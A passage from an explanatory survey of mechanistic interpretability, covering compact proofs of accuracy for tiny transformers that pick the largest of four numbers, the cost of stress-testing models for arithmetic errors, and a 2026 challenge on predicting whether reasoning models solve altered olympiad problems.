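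The problem also appeared in models trained to continue Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was worse for predictions that require a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name, than for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. A simplified account might therefore stay more accurate on new data when it describes a bag of heuristics than when it describes an algorithm, although these experiments didn't test arithmetic.

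### Proofs from the weights

Proving something about all possible inputs avoids the need to rely on a sample of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the next number down, and copies what it attends to.

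A program uses this description to calculate the model's guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program assumes the worst possible effect for every part of the model that the description does not explain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations, because a better explanation should give a higher guarantee or a shorter proof. The table shows the trade-off, averaged over the 151 models.

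| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five points weaker. Such a guarantee covers inputs that nobody has run, so the objection from Friedman and colleagues does not apply within the stated range of numbers. But it limits only the average error rate and doesn't show which inputs fail.

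Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is dependable only for numbers above about 6, so the model may fail on sequences made up entirely of smaller numbers. There are 2,401 of these among 16.8 million sequences, or one in 7,000, and a random test of 1,000 sequences would have an 87% chance of missing them all. An average model makes about 13,000 mistakes, so most of them must be on other sequences. The model may also fail on sequences like 49, 49, 49, 50, because the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention.

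This is the kind of prediction the strict standard requires, but the model is so small that a computer can try every input. The proofs are hard to extend to larger models. Real networks contain activity that looks like noise, and anyone writing a proof has to assume that the noise from different parts combines in the worst way. Even in these tiny models, some of the shorter proofs guaranteed only near-zero accuracy.

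### The cost of a stress test

Few methods find arithmetic failures better than a good stress test. Bie and colleagues tested each model on only 10,000 sums, without access to its weights. They found the carry errors that internal analyses had led researchers to expect, as well as misaligned operands, which studies of three-digit sums had given no reason to expect. The size of the misalignment also suggested its link to tokens, since Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places and the Gemini models by one.

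A tester could also notice carry errors without a theory, because a few hundred random three-digit additions would include dozens of the risky sums.

If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and one failure may not reveal the pattern. Testers could avoid most of that work if they could use an analysis of the model's internals to find the right kind of input, or even just to choose which stress test to build. But this advantage is mostly hypothetical for language models, because the failures in these studies were either common or already known to the researchers.

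### Models that reason in steps

Almost all the mechanisms described so far come from small models that answer at once, while the leading models of late 2026 reason in steps, use tools and prove open conjectures. They still compute each token in a single pass, so they may well contain similar heuristics and circuits. But they can check their steps or use a program for arithmetic, so their failures are more likely to come from a bad plan or an unnoticed mistake many steps earlier. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that such failures build up over long sequences of actions and that their mechanisms in realistic settings remain largely unknown.

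A 2026 competition tests whether internal analysis can help with longer reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) starts from olympiad problems that a model has solved correctly. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that gives the right answer for other values, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Entrants must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. This is close to the strict question, since a method can study the original solution and must predict what happens on new inputs, though the organisers choose the kind of change.

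For the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe of the model's internal state was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time (±10 points). The probe read only the last token of the problem, before the model had written any of its solution, so it could not have detected a shortcut the model took later.
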